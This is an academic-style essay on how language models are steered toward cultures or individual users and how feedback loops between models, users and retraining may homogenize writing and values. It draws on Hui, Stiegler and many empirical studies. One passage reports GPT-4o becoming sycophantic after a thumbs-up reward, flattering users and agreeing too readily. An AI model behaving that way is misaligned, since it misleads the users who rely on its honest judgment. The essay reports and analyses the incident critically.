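On the third test, these experiments mostly leave a community no way to refuse a question. Zhang and colleagues required a numerical answer. Wedgwood and colleagues told the models to pick the closest option if unsure, and counted hedged answers and refusals as missing. Some of Gemini's missing answers may have been reasonable objections to the question, but the score would not show this. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* gives members a larger part by asking them what their community values, although answering questions is still different from deciding what to ask.

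Ziaei's experiment with rewards is relevant to the fourth test because it shows how much depends on the objective. But Ziaei chose both the old reward and the new one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a Nigerian community could have changed either.

Wedgwood and colleagues come closest to the fifth test because they included three smaller models built for particular languages, Jais for Arabic, Airavata for Hindi and YandexGPT for Russian. None beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at forecasting its own region's survey answers, and Jais moved away from those answers. A community that switched from the large assistants to one of these models would therefore get a worse forecaster of its own opinions. This may not matter to the community, since people seldom need a model to tell them what others around them think.

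## What happens to a person's difference when a model adapts to that person?

In "Machine and Ecology", Hui describes a way of governing people by treating each one as an individual, which now supplements the older way of governing them in bulk. Personalizing a model may therefore be a way of governing its users, even though it seems to avoid the flattening that comes with a country setting, which applies the same national average to every Dane.

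Laws and regulations govern people in bulk and treat every subject as equal. Hui calls this kind of government "molar", a word for matter in large quantities. Since the twentieth century, technology has added a "molecular" kind, which treats each person as different from everyone else. It defines people by their relation to their surroundings, and machines constantly record that relation as data that others can profit from. Hui traces this to farming. People learned to steer livestock's behavior by controlling their surroundings, and he thinks they gradually came to manage themselves in a similar way. He also says the molecular kind became dominant during the coronavirus pandemic, but this is debatable because lockdowns shut whole cities at once.

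Hui connects this with what the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze called "societies of control" in his "Postscript on the Societies of Control" (1990). Deleuze contrasted molds, which press everyone into a fixed shape, with modulation, which keeps adjusting. Hui argues that Deleuze's phrase describes societies governed by automatic systems that set their own ends and regulate themselves, not just societies under surveillance.

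Car insurance shows how modulation can be uniform. Suppose an insurer puts a recorder in every car and charges, per month,

price = 40 + 2 × (hard stops) + 3 × (nights driven)

An insurer uses one formula, which counts hard stops and night trips, to set every driver's price each month. A driver with five hard stops and no night trips pays 50, while a nurse who brakes gently but drives to twelve night shifts pays 76. Nearly everyone pays a different price, and the price changes every month. The nurse can lower hers by driving less at night, but she can't make the formula count her reason for driving. One can infer from Hui's argument that treating everyone differently can still be a uniform way of governing.

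A uniform formula is not always a problem. A doctor who sets children's doses by body weight uses one formula for every child, and this works because weight is a large part of what matters for a dose. With a personalized model, we have to ask how much of what matters to a user is included in its variables, and whether the user can add a variable.

### Scoring answers for one user

Some research systems learn a user's preferences from choices between pairs of answers. They train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and the assistant then favors answers with high scores. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for every user. If half the users prefer formal answers and half prefer casual ones, it rates the two styles about equally and satisfies neither half.

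A factorized reward model gives each user a separate score:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here x is the question and y the answer. φ (phi) rates the answer on a short list of features, which are the same for all users, and w_u lists how much user u cares about each feature. The dot means that the program multiplies each rating by its weighting and adds up the results. (These weightings are separate from the weights inside the language model.)

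Suppose the features are brevity and warmth. Answer A rates 3 for brevity and 1 for warmth, and answer B rates 1 and 4. For a user with weightings of 0.8 and 0.2, A scores 2.6 and B scores 1.6. The model turns the gap into a probability:

P(u prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.6 − 1.6)) = 0.73

For a user with the opposite weights, A scores 1.4 and B scores 3.4, so the model's predicted probability that this user will choose B is 0.88.

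*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the features and the weightings together from the choices of many users. For each new user, it keeps the features fixed and learns only the weightings. The main attraction is that this takes little data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) needed only 10 to 20 choices from each new user.

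### A wish that looks like noise

Suppose the parent with the strict grandmother upstairs cares only whether the advice respects the grandmother. She compares four pairs of answers and always picks the respectful one. Compared with the other answer, the respectful one happens to be shorter and warmer in the first pair, shorter and colder in the second, longer and warmer in the third, and longer and colder in the fourth. Each difference in length or warmth is one point.

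Her choices are perfectly consistent, but the model cannot represent the pattern. The weightings that fit her choices best are 0 and 0, which give each one a probability of 50 percent, so the model cannot distinguish her from a user who tosses a coin. In Bose and colleagues' version, the weightings can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the best fit is 0.5 and 0.5, and the model treats her as someone who wants brevity and warmth equally.

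If developers add respect for the grandmother as a third feature, the answer she chose scores one point higher on it every time. With a weight of 3 on that feature and 0 on the others, the model gives each of her choices a probability of 95 percent, though nothing about her has changed.

In practice, the other features would rarely cancel out exactly. If respectful answers also tend to be warmer, the model will infer that she likes warmth, and it may then give her a very kind answer that tells her to ignore the grandmother.

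A new feature usually has to come from many users. Shenfeld and colleagues start with a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, and extract the few patterns that account for most of the variation. A wish shared by thousands of people can become one of these patterns, but a wish shared by three will probably drop out because it accounts for almost none of the variation.

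The features also affect which questions a new user gets. Shenfeld and colleagues' system generates two answers for the user to choose between, which differ as much as possible in the respect where the system is least certain. It learns as much from 15 such choices as from more than 40 random ones. But it tests only for differences that its features can express, so the parent would be asked about the grandmother only by accident.

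Brevity and warmth are fair examples of such features. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the eight features that one of their systems had learned from people's choices. The descriptions included "Conversational & Natural", "Thorough & Genuine" and "Empathetic & Principled". Most of these describe manner, although "Principled" may describe more than that.

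### How many features, and how well do they fit?

The lists of features are short. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six. Lee and colleagues tried between 4 and 20 and got the best results with 8 or 12, depending on the data. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, needed only two. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared several such methods using their default settings, which meant sixteen features for Shenfeld and colleagues' method and eight for Bose and colleagues'.

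Three of the papers tested their methods on new users from PRISM, a collection of feedback on language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The table gives the share of choices each model predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50 percent.

| Study | Shared features | Personalized model | One model for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Chosen from a range of 2 to 50 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
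| Cai and colleagues | 2 | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | 12 | 61.6% | 60.2% |

The later papers did not reproduce the large gain shown in the first row. When they ran Bose and colleagues' method, Cai and colleagues measured 63.1 percent and Lee and colleagues 59.7 percent, in both cases slightly below the model that treats everyone alike. The best current estimate is therefore that knowing which user is choosing adds about one percentage point.

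A shortage of data explains some of this, but probably not all of it, since PRISM users average fewer than six conversations each. In the two 2026 papers, personalization still added only one or two points on a dataset where each new user supplied 50 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

Simulated users are easier to fit than real people. In one benchmark, researchers create each user by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models in different proportions. On the most varied of these users, Lee and colleagues predicted 95.1 percent of choices, compared with 90.5 percent for a single shared model. But their method assumes that a user's preferences are a weighted sum of a few scores, and these users were built that way. The smaller gain with real people suggests that the assumption describes them less well, though real people are also less consistent. We can't tell from the accuracy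 figures whether a wrong prediction reflects an overlooked wish or a change of mind.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a small number of features is enough to capture the diversity of a population's preferences, but their result supports only the weaker claim that a small number is all a system can use with so little data per person. With about nine comparisons per new user, a system cannot estimate many weightings reliably, so extra features would stop helping even if people differed in a hundred ways. Shenfeld and colleagues note that more features can represent a user in finer detail but require more data from that user.

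For the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, Cai and colleagues' model correctly predicted only 37.9 percent of choices, which is worse than guessing. Luck alone could produce a figure this low. If the model were 65 percent accurate for everyone, and each user had nine test comparisons, as in Lee and colleagues' version of the data, the unluckiest tenth would still score about 37 percent. The figure therefore doesn't identify people whose wishes the features miss, though some users may well be badly served.

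Developers can also decide how much a puzzling user should influence the features. Cai and colleagues give more influence to users whose choices the model predicts badly. This raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users from 37.2 to 37.9 percent, and for new users overall from 64.5 to 64.9 percent. Lee and colleagues reduce the influence of a choice when the features the user seems to care about conflict. The parent's choices would then change the features less. Hui's recursive machine needs the unexpected and improves through it, but the designers of these systems choose how much unexpected choices change the features.

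These methods help some people. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers and learned each person's weightings from 15 of that person's choices. They then showed the volunteers personalized answers alongside ordinary ones from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67 percent of the time. The features came from simulated users, so the volunteers could influence only the weightings.

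### Nineteen values

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* replaces learned features with the 19 basic human values on Schwartz's list. Each user answers 57 questions, which give a score for each value relative to that person's own average. For every request, a language model classifies each value as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or clearly relevant (1). The system multiplies each value's score by its relevance rating and steers the answer toward the two values with the highest products.

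Suppose the parent asks whether to overrule the grandmother about bedtime:

| Value | Parent's score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tradition | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Personal security | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent thought | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

The system picks tradition and security. Humility is the value she holds most strongly, and she may see the whole question as one about humility, but the classifier has given it a relevance of zero, so the product is zero whatever her score. The paper acknowledges that the same situation can raise different values for different people, while a single classifier determines relevance for everyone, and suggests personalizing relevance too.

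Within these limits, the method works fairly well. The researchers chose 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans. They scored how closely the order of values in an answer matched the order in the user's profile, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The score was 0.131 without personalization. It rose to 0.292 when the prompt contained the full profile, and to 0.372 when it contained only the selected values. Adding small sets of weights trained for each value raised it to 0.522.

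A language model made these measurements, and human readers noticed a smaller difference. They rated the presence of the targeted values at 4.62 on a six-point scale when the prompt named those values, compared with 4.44 for ordinary answers. The researchers did not ask readers to rate values in the version with the highest match.

The method also worked less well for some users than for others, and it worked worst for values such as power, status and achievement. The paper suggests that these values conflict with a model's caring and cautious default. Personalization therefore works best for people who already resemble that default, though some people will be glad that a model is slow to encourage a love of power.

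### Can personalization protect a dissenter?

A personal setting may be a relief for people who disagree with their own culture. Bose and colleagues make a related argument for learning preferences from choices. They argue that sorting people by demographics or personality can overlook differences within a group, whereas individual weightings don't require anyone to belong to one. The value profile results support this, since telling the model a user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity produced a match of 0.133, practically the same as telling it nothing.

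*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) studies what models do when a personal preference conflicts with a custom. In one situation, a guest at a meal in India wants to start while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. In another, a guest in Ethiopia would rather have a separate portion than eat from the shared dish. The model must either follow the custom or allow the preference.

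The six main models differed greatly in how often they allowed people to follow their preferences over a custom. Llama did so most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. Mistral almost always followed the custom, even when both people in the situation preferred to ignore it. On average, the models allowed preferences more readily in Western and Latin American settings than in most of Asia and the Middle East. They also gave more freedom to visitors than to locals. That may be polite, since a foreigner can't know every rule, but it gives the least freedom to people who reject a custom of their own country.

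Borah and colleagues then asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in similar cases and what would be socially appropriate. Participants agreed with one another least when the situation was set in their own country. One explanation is that people know more exceptions to their own customs and have simpler ideas about foreign ones. People may therefore disagree about a rule of their own that looks settled to outsiders, and a model that enforces the rule can be stricter than they are.

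The models' answers did not reflect this disagreement well. Borah and colleagues gave each model a range of personas and checked whether its answers varied most in the cases that divided people. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, reached a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. It also followed custom more often than the participants did, although it was one of the more permissive models in the main test. OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, instead allowed preferences too often.

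GPT-4o wrote the preferences in the experiment, so they are plausible wishes rather than the wishes of actual dissenters. The two options also exclude asking the host whether one may start, which many guests would do.

Still, the study gives good reason to think that a country setting alone would serve many people badly. An assistant that knows a user's own view can give the guest in India advice that one relying on a national average would miss. This is an advantage over cultural steering on the first of the five tests, whether differences survive, provided that the system can represent the user's view.

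Personalization does less for the dissenter's standing in her culture. If she argues with her family about the custom, they may change their minds, or she may find out that a cousin agrees with her. If she tells an assistant, it adjusts the answers it gives her, and nobody else needs to hear about her disagreement. Another user who asks about Indian table manners may still get the rule without the disagreement, even if a thousand dissenters have each received excellent private advice. Developers could prevent this by having the model mention the disagreement to everyone who asks, but that is a different feature from personalization.

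An assistant should not always follow a personal preference. The host has wishes too, and an assistant that serves only the guest may help the guest ignore them.

### What a free-text instruction can do

The fixed lists are a problem for factorized models and value profiles, but custom instructions and memory work through text. The parent can write, "My children's grandmother lives upstairs, and I want advice that respects her," without needing a feature for grandmothers. She can also write something no questionnaire would cover, such as an instruction never to tell her what "most parents" do.

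This reply answers much of the objection. The uniform-formula argument is strong when the formula determines what may count, but free text determines far less of this. A text box is the same for everyone in the way a blank sheet of paper is, and we would not normally say that paper governs the people who write on it.

The model still has to act on what the user writes. Shenfeld and colleagues used PRISM participants' own written descriptions of how they wanted a model to behave as prompts. The resulting answers beat unpersonalized ones 61.9 percent of the time. The team's factorized model won 76.7 percent of the time after the user had made five choices and 80.2 percent after ten.

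Free text did worse, but the comparison favors the factorized model. Language models playing the participants chose the winning answers, and much of the data used to derive the features came from similar simulated judgments. Such judges may reward differences in style that the features describe well and overlook the grandmother. Still, the result suggests that people can't always put what they want into words, which is a good reason to learn from their choices as well.

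A system can also turn free descriptions back into categories. *P-GenRM* (2026) converts the preferences it infers for each user into a list of numbers, then groups similar lists into a set number of clusters. The cluster centers serve as the first version of its "user prototypes". It uses prototypes because inferred preferences are noisy and new users supply little feedback. Borrowing from similar users is sensible, but if the parent has no similar users, the nearest prototype may give the model little information about her.

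An instruction also doesn't change the company's own criteria. The parent can change the answers she gets, and she can refuse a question by telling the assistant not to ask it. This gives her, in her own conversations, part of what the third test requires for a community. But she can't decide how OpenAI judges whether ChatGPT has remembered her well, or whether an answer that satisfied her counts as a success if she later regrets it.

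## Do steered models feed back into the people and cultures they model?

If the parent later regrets an answer, the model doesn't change unless somebody records her regret and trains the model on it. Hui's argument depends on steps like this, because a loop is recursive only if the people the model has influenced go on to change it. If the model only influences people, as television does, a theory of recursion isn't needed to explain the effect.

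Alex Taek-Gwang Lee, who responded to *Kant Machine* in July 2026, thinks Hui uses "recursion" for several different operations. A function that calls itself, a thermostat's feedback, the adjustment of weights in training and the prediction of each next token all depend on an earlier state, but in different ways and for different purposes. Lee therefore denies that recursion can explain them all.

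Lee draws this lesson from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described nerve cells as switches that are either on or off. In a network with circular connections, a signal can keep circulating, so an event from long ago can still affect what the network does now. The network behaves as if it remembers, but the circular connections don't explain how a person remembers. Lee thinks the same caution applies to a machine that checks and revises its output, because doing so may look like reflection without being reflection.

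A deployed model normally runs on fixed weights, even during a long chat. If a company later trains a new version on users' reactions, it is the company that has changed the model. Describing this as the model's own development hides the role of the people who chose the data and the goals.

Lee is right about the model on its own. But Hui counts companies and cities among the systems that regulate themselves, so he could reply that the relevant system is the model together with its users, its maker and the next round of training. This larger system could form a loop, but only if each connection in it exists, and people can cut those connections. Hui's claim therefore becomes a factual one, to be checked in four places: within a conversation, in stored memory, in retraining on users' feedback, and in public writing that later becomes training data.

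### Within a conversation

A conversation is a feedback loop even when the model's weights stay fixed, because everything the user and the model write becomes part of the prompt for the next answer. If the model describes the parent's trouble with the grandmother as being about "boundaries" and the parent starts using the word, the rest of the chat will probably be about boundaries. The loop ends when the chat ends, unless the conversation has changed the parent.

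*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether such conversations change people's values. The researchers gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and rated how much they resembled the people in 19 short descriptions, one for each value on Schwartz's list. For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and named no values in the instructions.

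The conversations still shifted people's priorities from social toward personal values. On ratings from 1 to 6, the balance between the two moved 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more than in the group that only read, mainly because people gave higher ratings to self-enhancement values such as power and achievement. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

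Rahman and colleagues also found no sign that people became more alike in which values they put first, although they had shifted in the same direction. Talking took about four minutes longer than reading, so extra thinking time may explain part of the shift.

An effect that disappears within minutes can't build up from week to week, but someone who consults a model before every decision might be under its influence each time they decide. Decisions and texts also outlast the state of mind that produced them. Participants' advice shared more words with the messages their model had sent them than with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. If they had published that advice, it would have stayed online after their priorities had shifted back.

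### Through stored memory

When an assistant has memory, what a user reveals today affects the answers she gets next week. Those answers may lead her to reveal more, which gives the assistant more to store. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) looked for such effects among 992 people who talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's model had no memory, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

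Memory had much less effect than repeated sessions. People felt closer to the model and found it more useful with each session, but at about the same rate in all three groups. Memory did not make people accept more of the model's impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance, or regret more of what they had shared.

One result does look like the beginning of a loop. The researchers' count of personal disclosures rose by about 0.16 per session without memory and by about 0.25 with it. But the averages over the five days were 3.04 without memory and 3.34 with it, a difference just short of statistical significance, and participants reported no difference. The analysis was also exploratory, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

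A five-day study of relationship advice can't show whether people come to resemble what an assistant has stored about them. That feedback loop would matter most to the parent. It is plausible, but so far only a guess, that she may keep deferring to the grandmother for longer than she otherwise would if her assistant keeps tailoring its advice to that habit.

### Through users' feedback and retraining

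Companies do retrain models on users' reactions, so this loop exists. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes may have combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily instead. This supports Lee's point, since people at the company noticed where the loop was going and changed the rule.

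*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a longer-running loop at Meta, where users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create AI characters and chat with them. The team built 15 generations of the model behind these characters in about 20 months. For each generation, they sampled recent conversations, had trained annotators compare possible replies, retrained the model and tested the result. They also selected training examples by how likely a reply was to earn a thumbs-up or keep the user chatting. Seven of the eight generations that Meta released publicly increased engagement in week-long comparisons, by up to 8.8 percent in what the team calls breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

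The evidence from Meta fits Hui's description best. Users invent characters and conversations that nobody at Meta planned, the team uses them to improve the model, and the improved model keeps users more engaged. The goal stays the same throughout. The loop also made the model easier to steer, raising the rate at which characters followed their instructions from 59.2 to 84.8 percent. But we can't infer from higher engagement whether users in different countries have become more alike, and the loop ran only because people carried out each step.

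This feedback could be faster if models learned from conversations as they happened. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes this for deployed models, but its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, and it leaves continuous learning to future work.

### Through people's writing

The slowest loop is also the hardest for a single company to stop. Models help people write, people post the writing online, and later models learn from it. There is good experimental evidence for the first half of this loop.

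Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and the fourth asked a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. With suggestions, the average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a measure where identical texts score 1. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6 percent of the time for unaided texts and 83.5 percent for aided ones. For the leave request, which doesn't involve food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent.

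The suggestions moved Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations toward Americans' unaided style, and Americans' writing 0.12 toward Indians'. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while a text written with suggestions described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups. But some convergence was inevitable because about half of the Indians' text came from the model. The experiment also did not test how people wrote afterward without help.

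Agarwal and colleagues did not steer GPT-4o toward either culture. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing steered output. In that study, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three difficult emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first alone. For the other two, they were given AI drafts they could edit, one direct and one indirect. The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and other softening phrases per 100 words. The table shows how far each group's average moved from its unaided email.

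| Draft | Japanese writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.70 | −0.53 |
| Indirect | +0.23 | +4.90 |

A draft in the style typical of the writers' culture barely changed their average, while a mismatched one moved it 9 to 16 times as far. This supports cultural steering. The effect also isn't specific to Western-style drafts, since an indirect draft changed Americans at least as much as a direct one changed the Japanese. Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts for their strong contrast, so everyday drafts would probably have smaller effects.

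The averages don't show how much the differences within each group shrank. Everyone who wrote about the same situation with the same type of draft received an identical text, and on average between 87 and 95 percent of the words in the final emails came from it. In a regression of the changes, the coefficient for a writer's starting score was −0.93, so a one-point gap between two people's unaided emails shrank to about 0.07 points after both had used a draft. Some of this shrinkage would have happened anyway, because a single email measures someone's style imprecisely and each email dealt with a different situation. Still, people who send nine tenths of the same draft can't differ much. A matching draft can therefore preserve the difference between Japanese and American emails while removing most of the differences among Japanese ones.

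These results cover only the 97 percent of Japanese participants and 64 percent of American participants who chose to see both drafts. One American who declined said that writing from real feelings seemed more genuine.

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for traces of language models in published news. Juzek had GPT-4.1-mini complete up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the journalists'. In English, the verb "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the originals, and the model overused verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages. Juzek then took the 20 words that the model overused most in each language and counted them in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. On average, their frequency rose by 15.1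 percent, while the frequency of words that the model and the journalists had used about equally fell by 4.5 percent.

This suggests that models are influencing writers of many languages in similar ways. But the evidence doesn't show whether journalists are publishing a model's text or have picked up its vocabulary, and it concerns word choice, such as a preference for "emphasize", rather than cultural values.

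There is less evidence for the second half of the loop, in which later models learn from such writing and become narrower. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) considers Hakka, a Chinese language that has lost ground to Mandarin. If models support Hakka badly, its speakers may use another language with them, leaving less Hakka text for later models to learn from. Teachers may also reuse a model's standardized Hakka in their materials. But AI help could increase writing in Hakka without making it much more uniform. The paper treats the link between a model's narrowing and a community's use of its language as an open empirical question.

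### Did new versions of ChatGPT narrow what people wrote?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, tried to observe the whole loop. They worry about double counting. Suppose a user tells a model her opinion, its developers train it on opinions like hers, and the model later repeats the opinion to her. If she takes this for independent support, she becomes more confident, and the next model learns from her increased confidence. In their mathematical version, a group settles on a false belief when

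(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the model gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the model's belief. With 100 users, two weights above 0.1 are enough. The result assumes that nobody corrects for the repetition and that users never talk to one another, so it is a warning about a possible mechanism rather than a forecast.

Qiu and colleagues then examined nearly 840,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT's models through a public website over a year. New versions replaced old ones on known dates, so a sudden change in trend on those dates would suggest that the new versions contributed to it. By their main measure, the trend in the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward at all three replacements they could test.

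The other results are mixed. Over the whole year, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, new versions had a negative estimated effect on all six measures of variety, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may change what people use a model for, even if it wasn't trained on their earlier chats.

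### What would many rounds do to a culture?

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows what a complete loop could do. Let x be the distance between a culture's position on some question and the model's default answer. When someone asks for the culture's view, the model reproduces a share s of that distance, so its answer lies at sx. People then move a fraction a of the way toward the answer, and developers update the model to match the new position with the same share s. After one round, the distance is

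x′ = x + a(sx − x) = x × [1 − a(1 − s)]

With a = 0.1 and s = 0.5, each round multiplies the distance by 0.95, so it halves in about 14 rounds. With s = 1, the distance stays the same, however readily people follow the model. With a = 0.1 and s = 1.5, it grows by 5 percent a round and doubles in about 14 rounds, so the culture becomes an exaggerated version of itself.

Earlier experiments suggest that s varies widely. It is close to 0 for a fine-tuned model that gives every country the same answer, and close to 1 for one that reproduces a group's answers accurately. On indulgence, where the JEV model exaggerated the gap between Saudis and Americans, s is about 2.7 if we count the American position as the default.

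We know much less about a. Rahman and colleagues' participants had moved back by the next task. If people recover fully between rounds, the distance stays the same for any value of s. The formula also describes only a culture's average, which can stay the same while its members become more alike, as the matching email drafts show.

Research on chains of learners helps explain why a default might prevail in the long run. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) compares repeated training to experiments in which each learner studies what the previous one produced. In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish proved that if such learners update their beliefs by the rules of probability, the chain ends at whatever they expected before seeing any data. People in a related experiment settled on a simple rising line within four generations, whatever pattern the first person had studied. But when learners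 must also use what they have learned to communicate, these chains can produce languages that remain expressive. A culture whose members keep arguing with one another may keep its distinctions for the same reason.

People's own preferences also counteract a model's influence. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) give each writer a preferred style. If every writer gives the model's style a weight of λ and their own preferred style a weight of 1 − λ, the difference between any two writers settles at 1 − λ times the difference between their preferred styles. With λ = 0.5, half the difference remains. This holds whether the shared model stays fixed or developers keep retraining it on what people write, because retraining changes only the style toward which everyone moves.

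For Hui's argument this is an awkward result, because the loss of variety comes from sharing one model and the loop adds nothing to it. A loop can even protect variety if each writer has a personal model. Let ρ be the share of the new training data that comes from that writer instead of from everyone. The remaining difference is then

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

With λ = 0.5, it is 75 percent when ρ is two thirds and 100 percent when ρ is 1. Thejaswi and colleagues have not fitted these formulas to real writers, and they assume everyone conforms to the same degree. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, so people may stay different from one another while each hears mostly her own earlier opinions.

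A model can also pull people back toward their earlier views without any retraining. Suppose developers fit a model perfectly to a survey and never update it, and people's views then shift ten points for other reasons. If people now move a tenth of the way back toward the model's answer each round, half of the shift is gone after about seven rounds. If their own arguments also move them forward one point a round, they stay ten points from the old survey, because the model pulls them back one point a round (0.1 × 10 = 1). The fixed weights that Lee emphasizes cause this problem. Developers could solve it by surveying people again and retraining the model, but that would complete the loop that worries Hui.

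## Is it a loss for a culture to be taken into such a system?

Even if every part of this loop were in place, that alone would not make it harmful. English absorbed thousands of French words after the Norman Conquest of 1066, and few English speakers today consider that a loss. The English of the time had good reason to resent the conquest, but the new words were a minor part of it. Suppose a language model absorbs a culture in the sense that it can represent and use the culture's answers, idioms and stories, while its maker's aims stay the same. Anyone who calls this a loss has to explain what disappears and who is worse off.

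### Does new thought need things that don't fit?

Hui thinks that what disappears is a source of new ideas. Applied to language models, his argument has four steps:

1. New thinking starts when two ways of thinking are incompatible and people have to reorganize their ideas to cope with both.
2. A common technical system removes the incompatibility by turning each way of thinking into terms the system can handle.
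3. A world with one such system will therefore produce less new thinking.
4. New thinking is worth having, so everyone loses something, including people outside the culture.

Hui asserts the first step and, for modern technology in general, something close to the second. Extending it to language models is an inference.

The first step is Simondon's idea of "individuation", the process in which something new takes shape. Hui explained it to Kunstkritikk with Simondon's example of salt crystals. A solution that holds too much salt is unstable, and once it crosses a threshold, crystals form and spread until they reorganize the whole solution. Hui hopes that tensions between East and West, or between old traditions and new machines, can reorganize thinking in a similar way. His example in a conversation with e-flux is Giuseppe Castiglione (1688–1766), an Italian painter who spent half his life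 in China and combined Western and Chinese techniques.

Hui finds some meetings of traditions unsatisfying. Chinese academies later sent painters to Paris and Berlin and tried to fit realism into Chinese painting. He grants that this produced new styles and an exchange of skills, "but not much beyond". He doesn't explain how anyone could have predicted that Castiglione's attempt would succeed and this one would not. The first step is therefore a promising generalization from examples, but not yet a law.

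The second step relies on Hui's account of translation. He says that when East Asian countries modernized, translators were in such a hurry to find equivalents for European words like "technology" that they ignored the differences. A common system such as a language model can also hide these differences, because it supplies the standard equivalent instantly and a user who gets a fluent answer may never notice that the word fits badly. But she can also ask the model why it fits badly, and she will often get a fuller explanation than a dictionary offers.

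The salt crystals also create a difficulty for Hui, because the tension is gone once the salt has crystallized. A successful meeting of two traditions also resolves some of the incompatibility that started it, so he can't want every incompatibility to last. His argument works better as a claim about who does the reorganizing. Castiglione spent decades learning what Chinese painting required. Someone who asks an image generator for a horse in both styles gets a picture in seconds and learns neither style. A shared system makes it easier to skip the work, though it doesn't force anyone to. The experiments with AI writing suggestions don't test this claim, because they measured how similar people's texts became, not whether the writers had fewer new ideas.

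In Hui's view, borrowing from another culture is not in itself a loss. His 2017 essay lists the spread of Buddhism among the crises that led Chinese thinkers to reconsider how Qi (tools and utensils) relates to Dao (the way). Chinese monks developed Indian Buddhism into a new school, which later became Zen in Japan. This is adoption in Hui's sense, and the Chinese did it themselves, over centuries and through their own arguments. A culture that a language model absorbs is in the opposite position, because developers choose what the model takes from it. Its members can still adopt the model in turn, and Hui's argument does not show that they couldn't make something as new as Zen from it.

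### Why a society might need minds that differ

Hui's mentor, the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, thought that losing diversity endangers everyone, including people who have no interest in new philosophy. In *Noodiversity, technodiversity*, written during the first pandemic lockdown of 2020, he places noodiversity, a diversity of minds, beside Hui's technodiversity. He argues that calculation favors the probable and diversity consists of the improbable, so platforms that run more and more of life by calculation eliminate diversity. But they can't calculate everything, so unforeseen events will still occur, and by then people will have lost the variety that could have helped them cope. Stiegler also compares digital networks to the Guimbal turbine and explicitly puts their users in the place of the river.

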